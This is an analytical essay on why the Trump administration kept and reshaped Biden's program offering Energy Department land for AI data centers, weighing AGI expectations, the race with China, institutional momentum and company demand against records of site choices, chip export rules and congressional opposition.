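The department's questions placed no obligation on developers, and it would probably have asked about power and workers anyway. Its questions on chips and shared computing power are closer to Biden's particular concerns. Order 14141 was still in force, so the department could have told companies to expect a clean-power rule in their leases. It didn't, which was an early sign of which parts of the order Trump's officials meant to keep.

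Some laboratories used the notice to promote their own plans. Los Alamos was already upgrading the power supply of its supercomputing center, and its entry dealt largely with how a new data center would fit around that work. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory wanted a data center that would speed up fusion energy research. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed an 11-acre data center with 100 megawatts of power, about a tenth of what Biden's officials had in mind for a single site.

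This institutional momentum did not depend on loyalty to Biden's plan. The laboratories wanted computers, power and partners, and a new president's interest in AI gave them another chance to ask for them. But their enthusiasm did not decide the outcome. In July the Energy Department kept only four sites, including two of the places where national laboratories had offered land, Idaho and Oak Ridge.

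By then the Department of Energy was crediting Trump's latest policies. His AI Action Plan and executive orders directed agencies with "significant land portfolios" to look for data center sites (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*).

### Staff who stayed and offices that closed

Neelesh Nerurkar, the director of infrastructure policy in the department's Office of Policy, signed the April notice. According to his biography at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, he had been a senior adviser at the White House National Economic Council under Obama and Biden. He then served under Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, as deputy director of the Office of Policy, where his work included AI infrastructure. The Department of Energy's page about him also lists him as its acting principal deputy director.

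Nerurkar is the clearest example of an official who worked on energy policy for both presidents, but the biographies do not give the dates of his White House work or connect him to the drafting of Order 14141. His signature shows that an experienced Biden adviser handled the request under Trump, but not that he proposed it or persuaded Wright to approve it. He has since left the department.

The Department of Energy's Office of Policy had been working on data centers before Trump returned. In August 2024 it published *Clean Energy Resources to Meet Data Center Electricity Demand* (2024), a guide to the help available to developers. The office saw the growth in demand as "an opportunity to accelerate the build-out of clean energy solutions", as quoted in Data Center Frontier's *DOE Catalogs Clean Energy Resources, Tools to Help U.S. Data Centers* (2024). Eight months later, the office was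 still working on data centers but had changed the purpose to suit the new president, telling developers that federal land could help sustain American "global AI dominance".

The department's contacts with data center developers and utilities began in the spring of 2024, according to slides by Raparla (2024). That fall it also held a workshop on flexible electricity use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a nuclear workshop at Idaho National Laboratory. Trump's appointees therefore inherited staff who knew the companies and had spent most of a year working on their power problems.

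David Turk, Biden's deputy energy secretary, said that data centers' electricity demand was a top topic of discussion between outgoing and incoming officials during the handover, according to Scientific American's *Here's What's in 'Stargate,' the $500-Billion Trump-Endorsed Plan to Power U.S. AI*. In an early 2025 interview on the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange, Turk said he had spoken with Wright a few times and described the department's career staff as "very willing and eager and interested in serving whoever's elected president".

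In April 2025 Turk told a House committee that both administrations had advanced the use of federal land for AI (Turk (2025), in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*). He knew the department's work well, but he had a reason to emphasize common ground, since he was trying to persuade the Republican-majority committee to keep tax credits for clean power. One of his arguments was that solar, wind and batteries were the fastest way to supply new data centers.

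Turk also said that Trump's cost-cutting team was "gutting" the department's personnel. Later that year, nearly 200 employees received layoff notices, including staff in several clean-energy offices, according to Heatmap. On November 20, 2025, the department announced that it would close several clean-energy offices and create new divisions for AI, critical minerals and fusion (Mintz's *Washington Update* (2025)).

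Trump's appointees closed the clean-energy offices even though those offices had staff, legal powers and projects under way, so momentum alone cannot explain why the data center work continued. It continued because his appointees wanted it. Experienced staff help explain why the department could publish a detailed notice so soon and why the notice resembles Biden's order, but they could not have kept the program going if Wright had opposed it.

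### Old leasing powers and Cold War land

In the April notice, the department cited two statutes that let it grant leases or other rights to use its land. The main one is section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. 2201(g)). For the planned Paducah lease, it later relied mainly on the Hall Amendment, part of 42 U.S.C. 7256, which it had not cited in April. The department therefore had several legal routes, all older than either president's order. But it had held these powers for decades without seeking frontier AI data centers, so they don't explain why it made the offer in 2025.

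By the time Biden took office, the department had also spent decades looking for new uses for its Cold War sites. It began cleaning up Portsmouth in 1989 and, until 2001, leased production facilities there to private companies. In 2015 it transferred land near Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to the city of Richland, Washington, for economic development. A document for the National Governors Association (2023) lists another transfer in 2018, for community reuse in Ohio.

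As cleanup advanced, more land became a candidate for reuse. According to the Department of Energy's *EM Strategic Vision 2024* (2024), the area under active cleanup had shrunk by 90%, from about 3,300 square miles to fewer than 300. Significant work remained at 14 sites, including Portsmouth and all four sites the department chose for data centers in July 2025.

Two of these sites were designed for amounts of electricity and water that would be hard to provide elsewhere. The old enrichment plant at Paducah was designed to draw up to 3 gigawatts of electricity, and its water system was designed for 30 million gallons a day. The figures for the Portsmouth plant were 2.2 gigawatts and 40 million gallons. Officials looking for a place to put a gigawatt data center would have noticed both sites under any president.

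Local organizations also had an interest in reusing the sites. Under the April notice, developers would need input from the Paducah Area Community Reuse Organization and, at Portsmouth, from the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative. These groups would remain whoever was president and could press each new administration to bring in employers, though they may not have asked for data centers in particular.

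### Cleanup to Clean Energy

The closest model for the data center program was Cleanup to Clean Energy, which Biden's energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, launched in 2023. The Department of Energy offered about 70,000 acres at five former or current nuclear sites for clean power projects, according to its *DOE Launches First-Ever 'Cleanup to Clean Energy' Initiative*. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 34 No. 30* reported that the department was looking for developers with experience on projects of about 200 megawatts. In Idaho, the department expected mostly nuclear proposals because earlier agreements had reserved large areas there for nuclear use.

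The procedure was much like the later one for data centers. The Department of Energy issued requests for information in 2023 to find companies interested in leasing land at Hanford, Savannah River and Idaho. It then asked companies to submit their qualifications for all five sites, and planned to sign land agreements in the fall of 2024 (Department of Energy's *Events and Updates*). Perkins Coie reports that the department selected solar projects in Nevada, Idaho and South Carolina. The department also awarded a project at Hanford, according to its page on the program.

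By early 2025, the department had recent experience offering nuclear land to private energy companies, from the first questions to the choice of developers. The April notice referred companies to this program for examples of terms that a data center lease might include. It described the program as a "recent DOE initiative to locate energy generation on DOE lands". The program's name, which includes the words "clean energy", appeared only in the web link.

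The reference is direct evidence that Trump's department reused a Biden program. The lists of sites show a weaker connection:

| Site | Clean power, 2023 | Data centers, April 2025 | Data centers, July 2025 | Developer by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Savannah River | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanford | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nevada National Security Site | Yes | No | No | No |
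| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oak Ridge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paducah | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Portsmouth | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The department seems to have kept the method it used for Cleanup to Clean Energy but searched again for sites that suited data centers. Only two of that program's five sites appeared on the April list, though both reached the final four. If staff had just relabeled the program, Hanford and Nevada should have been on the list too. The two most advanced data center projects, at Portsmouth and Paducah, are on land that was never part of the program.

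Even at Savannah River, different people may have run the two programs. The National Nuclear Security Administration took ownership of the site on October 1, 2024, and ran the later data center competition.

### What companies asked for under Biden

The rival explanation is that both administrations were responding to the same companies. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended Biden's September 2024 White House meeting on data centers, four months before he signed Order 14141.

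Government Technology reports that in the months before the order, OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to remove obstacles to huge investments in data centers and energy. OpenAI wanted sites of 5 gigawatts each. In January 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Biden's National Security Council used the same figure when he forecast demand for training sites. Officials may have based their estimate of the country's needs partly on OpenAI's request.

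The timing is consistent with company influence, but officials had other reasons to act. The Department of Energy estimated in *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) that data centers' electricity use had tripled in a decade and would keep growing quickly. The government might have wanted to plan for that growth even if no chief executive had visited the White House.

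Biden also attached conditions that companies probably did not request, including clean power for every hour of the day and limits on some investors. Even if the companies got him to act, they did not control the terms. The reporting also does not show that they asked for federal land. They wanted electricity and places to build, and officials may have offered government land because it was one of the few things Washington could provide without new money from Congress.

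### Stargate and Trump's first day

Trump gave his answer about Order 14141 at the end of an event announcing Stargate, a venture to build AI data centers. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son were beside him. The companies planned to spend $100 billion immediately and at least $500 billion over four years. The Emirati investment firm MGX was another lead investor, and Microsoft and Nvidia were partners.

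All three executives gave Trump credit. Ellison said the project would have been "impossible" without him, and Son said, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." But Ellison also said ten buildings were already under construction in Texas. The news site The Information had reported on plans for Stargate in March 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI*. PBS News' *Trump expected to announce $500 billion in investments for AI infrastructure* traced the plans to Biden's presidency as well.

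The project therefore did not begin with Trump's election. Son could still have meant that SoftBank increased its own commitment because Trump won. He had promised $100 billion in December, and Trump had asked him for $200 billion. Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, wrote that the companies did not "actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied this. The announcement is better evidence of what the companies hoped to build and how they wanted to treat a new president than of what they would spend.

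Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity and to let them build power plants at their data centers. Immediately after saying he would keep Biden's order, he praised the three executives and said, "we're going to make it as easy as we can for them". His reason was that other countries wanted their investment too. The same policy served both the companies and competition with foreign rivals, so the exchange doesn't show which mattered more to him.

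None of the three executives mentioned federal land, and their companies were already building their first site without Biden's leasing program. Two of them mentioned AGI. Son said it was coming "very, very soon", and Altman talked about building it in the United States. Trump responded by asking Altman what the technology would do for medical research. He showed more interest in jobs, investment and cures for disease than in imminent AGI.

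### The same companies under both presidents

Other technology executives welcomed Trump's approach that week. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said his team wanted to "clear away some of the impediments to investing" in data centers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, praised the team's "willingness to lean in". In February OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, traveled with Wright to Oak Ridge, two months before the department put land there on its list.

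That trip shows that OpenAI had easy access to the energy secretary, but it is not evidence that the company won anything at Oak Ridge. The department later turned down, for the time being, the proposals it had received for the site, and there is no public sign that OpenAI submitted one.

The link between company access and federal land is stronger at Portsmouth. Three of the companies behind Stargate are involved in that project: SoftBank through its subsidiary SB Energy, OpenAI as the main customer and Nvidia as an investor. OpenAI and Nvidia had also attended Biden's meeting in September 2024. But the companies joined the project more than a year after the Stargate announcement, part of the money came through a trade deal, and much of the campus will be on private land. Their role does not show that they pressed Trump to keep the leasing program in January 2025.

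Companies also adapted to what each administration favored. In his April 2025 testimony, Turk quoted John Ketchum, head of the power company NextEra, calling renewables and batteries the "cheapest, fastest, and easiest way to meet surging power demand". In 2026 NextEra agreed to supply the Paducah campus from new gas plants and batteries. It may have changed its offer to suit Trump's officials, or decided that gas was better for a data center that runs day and night. Either way, a company that can work under both policies has less reason to fight for either.

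Companies' replies to the April 2025 notice would be the best evidence of how much they wanted federal land. The notice's stated purpose was to assess industry interest, and its first question was which sites companies preferred. But the department promised not to reveal which companies were interested in which places and said it would not publish the collected responses. It reduced 16 sites to four after reading the replies, but outsiders cannot tell whether companies had asked for those four.

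## Weighing the explanations against the record

None of the four explanations accounts for everything Trump kept and everything he dropped. The race assumption fits both presidents' support for building data centers in the United States, but not Trump's decision to let China buy stronger American chips. Institutional momentum helps explain how quickly the Energy Department acted in 2025, yet Trump reversed support for wind and solar power, which had far more momentum. Company demand fits most of the changes he made, although there is little direct evidence that companies asked for federal land. The belief that AGI is imminent fits the record worst, at least under Trump.

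### Continuity or rupture

Commentators disagreed from the start about whether Trump would continue Biden's policy. On the day Biden signed Order 14141, Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) grouped it with the climate actions that Trump planned to revoke and noted that it mentioned "clean power" a dozen times. Soon afterwards, Gravel2Gavel's legal blog post *Something Biden and Trump Can Agree On?* emphasized the order's attempt to reduce regulatory barriers and the risks of falling behind in building AI infrastructure.

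The Atlantic Council, which also hoped for continuity, thought the order's largest effects would be on the country's energy capacity rather than on data centers. Trump gave these commentators some encouragement when he said, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers" (quoted in Shivaram 2025).

After Trump revoked the order, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described his new order as a policy shift that freed developers on federal land from extensive climate and diversity requirements. This echoed the White House's account, including its doubtful claim about diversity requirements.

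Most of this disagreement is about which part of the policy matters. Roll Call and Mayer Brown focused on the conditions, which Trump dropped, while Gravel2Gavel and Shivaram focused on land and permits, which he kept. A good explanation should account for both why a president who disliked most of Biden's work kept offering federal land and why he offered it on such different terms.

### How each explanation could fail

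An explanation that fits any outcome is of little use, so each of the four needs a version that evidence could contradict.

Under the AGI-imminence explanation, the officials who made the main decisions expected AGI within a few years and wanted American companies to build it first. If that is right, they would have put frontier training sites ahead of other data centers and fought hard against delays. The explanation fails if they gave the land to other uses or if they let the sites slip past the date when they expected AGI without trying hard to prevent it.

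Under the race assumption without AGI, officials wanted the US to have more and better AI than China, whatever AI turned out to be capable of. They could have accepted delays at any one site, but they would have had reason not to help China obtain much more computing power, so the explanation is much weaker if they did.

If institutional momentum caused the continuity, Trump's AI infrastructure policy should repeat the wording, dates and places in Biden's, and other programs with at least as much momentum should also have survived the change of president.

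The last explanation is that company and economic demand drove the continuity. If it is right, firms should have competed for the sites, and Trump should have kept the policies developers valued and removed those that cost them money. The explanation fails if few companies wanted the sites, or if officials repeatedly chose policies the industry opposed.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

No one can observe what AI infrastructure policy would have been in 2025 under a different president. To study single cases like this one, political scientists use process tracing, in which they work out what evidence each possible cause should have left and then look for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of test by how much they can prove.

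Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing one adds little support. If detectives suspect a man of robbing a bank in Columbus, proof that he was in Denver that day clears him, but proof that he was in Columbus does little to convict him, because hundreds of thousands of other people were there too.

A smoking-gun test works the other way round. If the police find the stolen money in the suspect's garage, they have strong evidence against him. If they don't find it, he could still be guilty and have hidden it somewhere else.

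Company demand passes one hoop test, because several companies bid for sites at Oak Ridge and developers came forward for Paducah and Savannah River. The AGI-imminence explanation passes its equivalent test only if the people who made the decisions expected AGI soon. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan publicly rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, but other officials disagreed with him, and Trump's own expectations are unknown. The explanation is therefore in doubt, but it does not clearly fail the test.

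The strongest evidence that the policy continued through momentum is the wording about transmission costs that the Energy Department's April 2025 notice shares with Biden's order. But the shared wording doesn't show that momentum was the cause, because staff could have copied it while carrying out a decision that Trump had made for his own reasons.

The best evidence for the other explanations is missing. A company's letter asking Trump to keep the leasing program would strongly support company demand, and an internal memo linking the sites to Chinese construction would do the same for the race assumption, but neither is public. Most of the available evidence is weaker than a good hoop test or a smoking gun, so it makes an explanation more or less likely without confirming it or ruling it out.

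| Explanation | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-imminence belief | Officials reserve land for frontier training | Biden did; Trump opened it to any large AI data center | Fits Biden only |
| AGI-imminence belief | Officials push hard to open sites within a few years | Trump dropped the deadlines; full completion moved to 2031 or 2032 | Poor fit |
| Race assumption | Both presidents cite foreign rivals | Both did, often | Fits, but weak evidence |
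| Race assumption | Neither president helps China get more computing power | Trump allowed sales of stronger chips to China | Poor fit |
| Institutional momentum | Earlier wording, dates and sites reappear | Wording and dates did in April 2025; most sites were new | Partial fit |
| Institutional momentum | Other established programs survive too | Trump reversed support for wind and solar power | Poor fit |
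| Company demand | Companies compete for the sites | Several did, though Idaho has no developer | Fits |
| Company demand | Trump keeps what helps developers and drops what costs them | He dropped the clean-power rule, but developers still pay for construction and grid upgrades | Mostly fits |

### A worked example with invented figures

Bennett (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, Spring 2014) points out that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, a way of revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Writing out the calculation makes it easier to see how a judgment was reached.

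Suppose an analyst considers each explanation equally likely to be the main reason Trump kept offering federal land. The analyst then learns that Trump dropped Biden's requirement that the data centers be capable of frontier AI work, and estimates how likely that decision would have been under each explanation. The figures below are invented.

| Main reason | Starting chance | Chance of dropping the requirement if this were the reason | Product | Updated chance |
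|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-imminence belief | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Race assumption | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Institutional momentum | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Company demand | 25% | 70% | 17.5% | 44% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% | 100% |

Each product is the starting chance multiplied by the estimate in the next column. The updated chance is that product divided by the sum of all four products. For the AGI-imminence belief, it is 2.5 divided by 40, or about 6%.

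The estimates rest on a rough argument. Officials who expected AGI soon would have wanted to reserve land for training. Staff who were only continuing Biden's policy would probably have copied his definition. Companies would have welcomed a wider program, since they also need data centers to serve their customers.

Those figures can reasonably be disputed. Officials who expected AGI may have thought the requirement was unnecessary because frontier developers would take the best sites anyway. If the estimate for that explanation rises from 10% to 30%, its updated probability is about 17%. The evidence still counts against it, but much less strongly.

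The calculation has two limits. It treats the explanations as competing for main reason, but a company's request may have succeeded because an official was worried about China. An analyst also can't repeat the calculation for each condition Trump dropped and count each result as separate evidence. Trump revoked all of Order 14141 in one sentence, so much of what looks like a series of decisions may have been a single one.

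### Wind and solar power

Momentum alone does not explain which policies survive a change of president. Federal support for wind and solar power had more momentum than Biden's data center program but fared worse in Trump's second term. Congress created a tax credit for wind power in 1992 and renewed it repeatedly, including during Trump's first term. By 2025, power companies, factories, landowners and lenders had money at stake in wind and solar, while the data center program had no tenants.

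On his first day back in office, Trump halted new leases for wind farms in federal waters and paused new federal approvals for wind projects on land and at sea. In July 2025 he signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended the main tax credits for wind and solar projects early. To still qualify for the credits, developers had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027. Nineteen days later he signed the order that kept federal land open to data centers.

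This makes it hard to explain the continuity by momentum alone. The political scientist Paul Pierson has argued that policies become harder to reverse as people and firms make investments that depend on them. By that reasoning, the wind and solar credits should have outlasted a six-month-old leasing plan that no company had yet used.

The best reply is that momentum matters only when the new president doesn't object. Trump opposed wind power but liked the idea of data centers on federal land, so the staff working on data centers could continue. That is probably right, but it makes momentum a smaller cause. Momentum can explain how fast and in what form the department carried out a policy Trump already favored, but it explains much less about why he favored it.

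Another political scientist, John Kingdon, observed that officials and advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. This suggests a more specific prediction, that a program should survive if its supporters can link it to something the new president wants. The Energy Department did this with its old nuclear land. David Turk, Biden's deputy energy secretary, tried the same approach when he promoted wind, solar and batteries as the fastest way to power data centers. But the link to AI did not save the tax credits for these technologies, which Trump and his party disliked and Congress cut.

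The reversal also counts against explanations based on urgency. If Turk was right about speed, an administration that wanted data centers running as soon as possible should have kept some help for solar power and batteries. Trump's officials could answer that gas plants are better suited to data centers, which run all night. But new gas plants also take years to build, so officials in a great hurry would probably have kept both options.

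The company-demand explanation has a similar difficulty, since wind and solar developers are companies too, and some large technology firms buy their power. It works only if Trump listened to some industries and not others. He plainly did, but that makes his own preferences part of the explanation.

### Chip exports and the race with China

Chip exports are a harder test for the race assumption. A country that wants to stay ahead of China in computing power can build more data centers at home, sell China fewer chips, or do both. Biden acted on both in the same week, but Trump has backed data centers without consistently restricting chip sales.

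Biden's chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out on January 13, 2025, the day before Order 14141. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries would each be limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. American companies seeking a general authorization to build data centers abroad would have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

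Gibson Dunn, a law firm, told its clients on January 30 to prepare for the rule because it expected enough of the rule to take effect under Trump. The firm reasoned that many agencies had worked on the rule together (institutional momentum) and that the foreign threats behind it had not changed (the race assumption).

The forecast proved wrong within four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the decision on May 13, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

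Momentum does not easily explain why the leasing program survived and the chip rule did not. Supporters of that explanation can reply that nobody had yet built anything around the rule, but nobody had signed a lease under Order 14141 either, and both policies had only four months to gain momentum.

The race assumption is easier to defend. Most of the new limits applied to countries other than China, including some NATO members, Israel and Singapore. On the day the bureau dropped the rule, it also warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. An official who wanted the world to run on American technology, as David Sacks did, could have opposed the rule because of the race with China.

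The next change, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, is harder to defend that way. Trump announced it on December 8, 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On January 15, 2026, officials stopped presuming they would refuse such sales and began considering each application on its merits.

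The bureau set limits on the new policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Shipments of any one chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the US. Officials would still normally refuse applications for more powerful chips.

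These terms fit one version of the race assumption, in which the US tries to have more computing power than China without trying to deny China the technology altogether. They don't fit the stricter version, in which officials avoid giving China more computing power. The bureau justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but that leadership had also been Biden's reason for tighter controls. If the race can justify both selling chips to China and withholding them, it doesn't explain much about chip policy.

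The belief that AGI is imminent fits the record even less well. Someone who expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, would have little reason to sell a rival good training chips. The best reply is that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's most powerful chip, so the US would keep its lead, but that lead would be small, and relying on it would be a large risk for someone with these beliefs.

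Company demand fits the H200 decision well, since Nvidia could make a lot of money from the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. This shows that a senior official wanted the sales to go ahead, but not whether he was acting to benefit Nvidia.

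In November 2026 policy moved back toward restriction. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centers outside China, a gap that Biden's Diffusion Rule had tried to close. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in force from November 19, that covers data centers providing significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there. The government wanted to make it harder for companies based in embargoed countries to train advanced AI models, according to the text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

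Gibson Dunn's forecast turned out partly right, about 18 months after it had seemed to fail, because a threat that both administrations recognized eventually brought back part of Biden's policy. The rule is also evidence against the simplest version of the company-demand explanation, because it restricts sales that chipmakers had been free to make.

The long delay had little to do with career staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an Axios report that Commerce had held back for a year even though Trump had approved action three times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted new limits, but Commerce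 Secretary Howard Lutnick worried that they would increase trade tensions with China.

Trump described this as a dispute between one man who wanted to be "friendly with China" and another who wanted "a blow up", and said he understood both. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal involving a company accused of diverting chips to China, so events may have forced the decision. On the day the rule took effect, Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, but they left their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

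None of the four explanations includes Lutnick's reported motive of protecting trade relations. The episode suggests that Trump's administration had no settled view of what the race with China required beyond building more at home. His officials rarely disagreed in public about the need to build, and data centers on federal land did not require them to choose between competing with China and trading with it.

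### What the later completion dates show

Full completion at Paducah and Portsmouth has slipped from Biden's target of the end of 2027 to 2031 or 2032. Someone who expected AGI around 2028 should have found that delay alarming.

However, the delay is smaller than those dates suggest, because the later dates partly reflect much larger campuses. Biden's officials had in mind sites of about a gigawatt each, and OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth in 2028. On that schedule, one site would have roughly the planned computing capacity after a delay closer to one year than to four.

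Officials who believed AGI was near could also point out that companies were building large training sites on private land, so the country was not relying on the federal sites. Greater urgency also could not make turbines or electrical transformers arrive faster.

These are good replies, but they leave out what officials could control. Trump's order has no deadlines for choosing sites or signing leases. The Energy Department turned down bids at Oak Ridge, for the time being, to concentrate on two other sites. If its leaders had thought a year's delay might decide who built AGI first, they could have hired more people to negotiate leases or asked the White House for help. There is no public sign that they did either on a large scale. The delay is therefore still evidence against the idea that officials under Trump believed AGI was imminent, though weaker than the four-year gap between the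 dates suggests.

This reveals little about Biden's team, which left office before these events. But some of Biden's stated reasons did not depend on AGI. The opening of his administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) cites AI's growing importance in logistics, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

The delay fits the race assumption better. In a contest that could last decades, ten gigawatts in 2032 may be worth more than one gigawatt in 2027. The delay fits company demand better still, because a developer has good reason to build in phases as customers, loans and power plants become available. OpenAI's plan for Portsmouth follows that pattern.

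The dates are mixed evidence for momentum. Biden's 2027 target reappeared in the department's April 2025 notice, as we would expect under that explanation, but it had little effect on what followed. Staff apparently kept the target but could not preserve the urgency behind it.

### Opposition in both parties

Biden and Trump both acted on what the Biden aide Navtej Dhillon had called a "bipartisan imperative", but support from two presidents is a narrow form of bipartisanship. By late 2026, many politicians and voters in both parties opposed the data centers.

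On November 17, 2026, a group of House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They wanted Congress to pass a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat. The bill would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The reasons for the moratorium therefore include AI safety as well as local complaints about electricity and water.

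The proposal carried more weight because Democrats had just won control of the House and Senate. One supporter, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor. Another, Chellie Pingree, is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, one of the agencies Trump told to offer land. Neither position would be enough to pass a moratorium, which Trump could veto.

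Some Republicans have moved in the same direction. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act before it lost its majority and included a data center moratorium among his proposals. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had sponsored a bill to make data centers supply their own power. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums.

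Most critics in Congress want less than a national halt to data center construction. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) described restrictions on giant data centers as a rare issue with strong support in both parties, citing the House bill on who pays for their electricity. Trump supported a similar measure from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, but Democrats blocked it. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, distinguished a coalition that demands accountability from one prepared to stop construction nationwide. Congress already has a coalition for accountability, and the group prepared to stop construction is much smaller.

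Voters expressed stronger opposition in November, when they approved more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict construction. Communities that hold such votes probably have a developer interested already, so the results are a poor measure of national opinion. Sanders claimed after the election that most Americans wanted a moratorium, but he is the idea's leading advocate. In the September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent harm, but that concern was about safety, and some of those respondents may have been content with the buildings.

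Even with those cautions, the opposition makes it unlikely that Trump kept promoting data centers because voters demanded them. On December 3, a month after an election in which the issue had hurt his party, he signed the new permitting law. The race assumption and company demand can each explain why he would accept that political damage. Electricity costs were the one complaint he could address without slowing construction, and he had spent much of 2026 asking companies to pay for their own electricity.
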